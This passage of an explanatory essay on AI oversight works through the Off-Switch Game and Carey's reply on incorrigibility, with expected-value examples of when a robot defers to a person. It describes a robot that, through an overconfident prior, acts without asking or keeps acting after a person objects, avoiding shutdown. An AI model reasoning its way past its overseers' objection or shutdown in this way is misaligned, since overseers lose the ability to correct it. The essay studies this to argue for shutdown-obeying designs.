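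A system can also abstain and pass a case to a person when its best option has a higher expected loss than asking does. This helps only with uncertainty that the system's probabilities reflect. When the true chance of rain was 0.4, the forecaster that considered only chances of 0.9 and 0.1 would usually have left the barrier down without asking anyone. Abstaining can also be unsafe, because someone still has to decide about the barrier before the rain comes.

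### Letting people correct the system

A person who can switch a system off may catch mistakes that its designers never thought of. But a system that chooses whichever action it calculates to be best might have a reason to prevent the person from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models this problem. A robot that aims to maximise a person's utility can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Only the person knows the action's utility, U. If the robot proposes the action, the person allows it when U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, which has a utility of 0.

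By the robot's probabilities, acting is worth E[U], the expected value of U, and deferring to the person is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the person blocks the action whenever U is negative. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. For example, if the robot gives a probability of 60% to U = 10 and 40% to U = −10, the expected value is 2 for acting and 6 for deferring.

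People also make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, deferring has an expected value of 10 × (0.6 − e), which is higher than 2 only if e is below 0.4. In this example, deferring is better only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it acted.

Carey replied in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the robot's reason to defer depends on a suitable prior. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an approach in which a machine learns what a person wants by interacting with them.) He described cases in which programmers' errors leave a robot with no incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, suppose the robot gives a probability of 99% to U = 10 and 1% to U = −10, and the person decides wrongly 5% of the time. Acting has an expected value of 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so the robot acts without asking. If such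 actions are in fact good only 60% of the time, acting yields 2 on average, while deferring would have yielded 5.5.

The robot may still act even if the person objects first. By Bayes's rule, the objection lowers the robot's probability that the action is good from 99% to 84%, and acting still has a positive expected value. If the robot had started from the true 60%, the same objection would have lowered the probability to 7%, and the robot would have stopped.

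Coherence can't correct the robot's overconfidence. If its beliefs are countably additive, Dawid's theorem applies, and when the robot rates actions 99% likely to be good, it must expect about 99% of them to be good. It can learn from objections and bad outcomes, but only as its prior allows, and the prior contains the error. Carey therefore argued for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions than a correct prior, for example that one small, verified part of the system works correctly. Such a system would also obey when the person is wrong, so its designers give up some good actions to be able to stop bad ones.

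Human overseers also learn only from the past, so the two-worlds proof applies to them. Any estimate of how often they decide wrongly comes from earlier cases, so it may not hold in an unprecedented one.

People can still improve on a system when they have information that it lacks. Staff at the Michigan hospital knew about the pandemic when they switched off Epic's sepsis program. In the off-switch game, the person's advantage is knowing what they want. But in practice they also have to predict whether the system's action will achieve it, and on short-range questions the best AI systems may now predict as well as skilled people. An overseer who relies on the same records as the system is likely to miss the same changes, while someone who goes to look at the river may notice a change that the records don't yet show.
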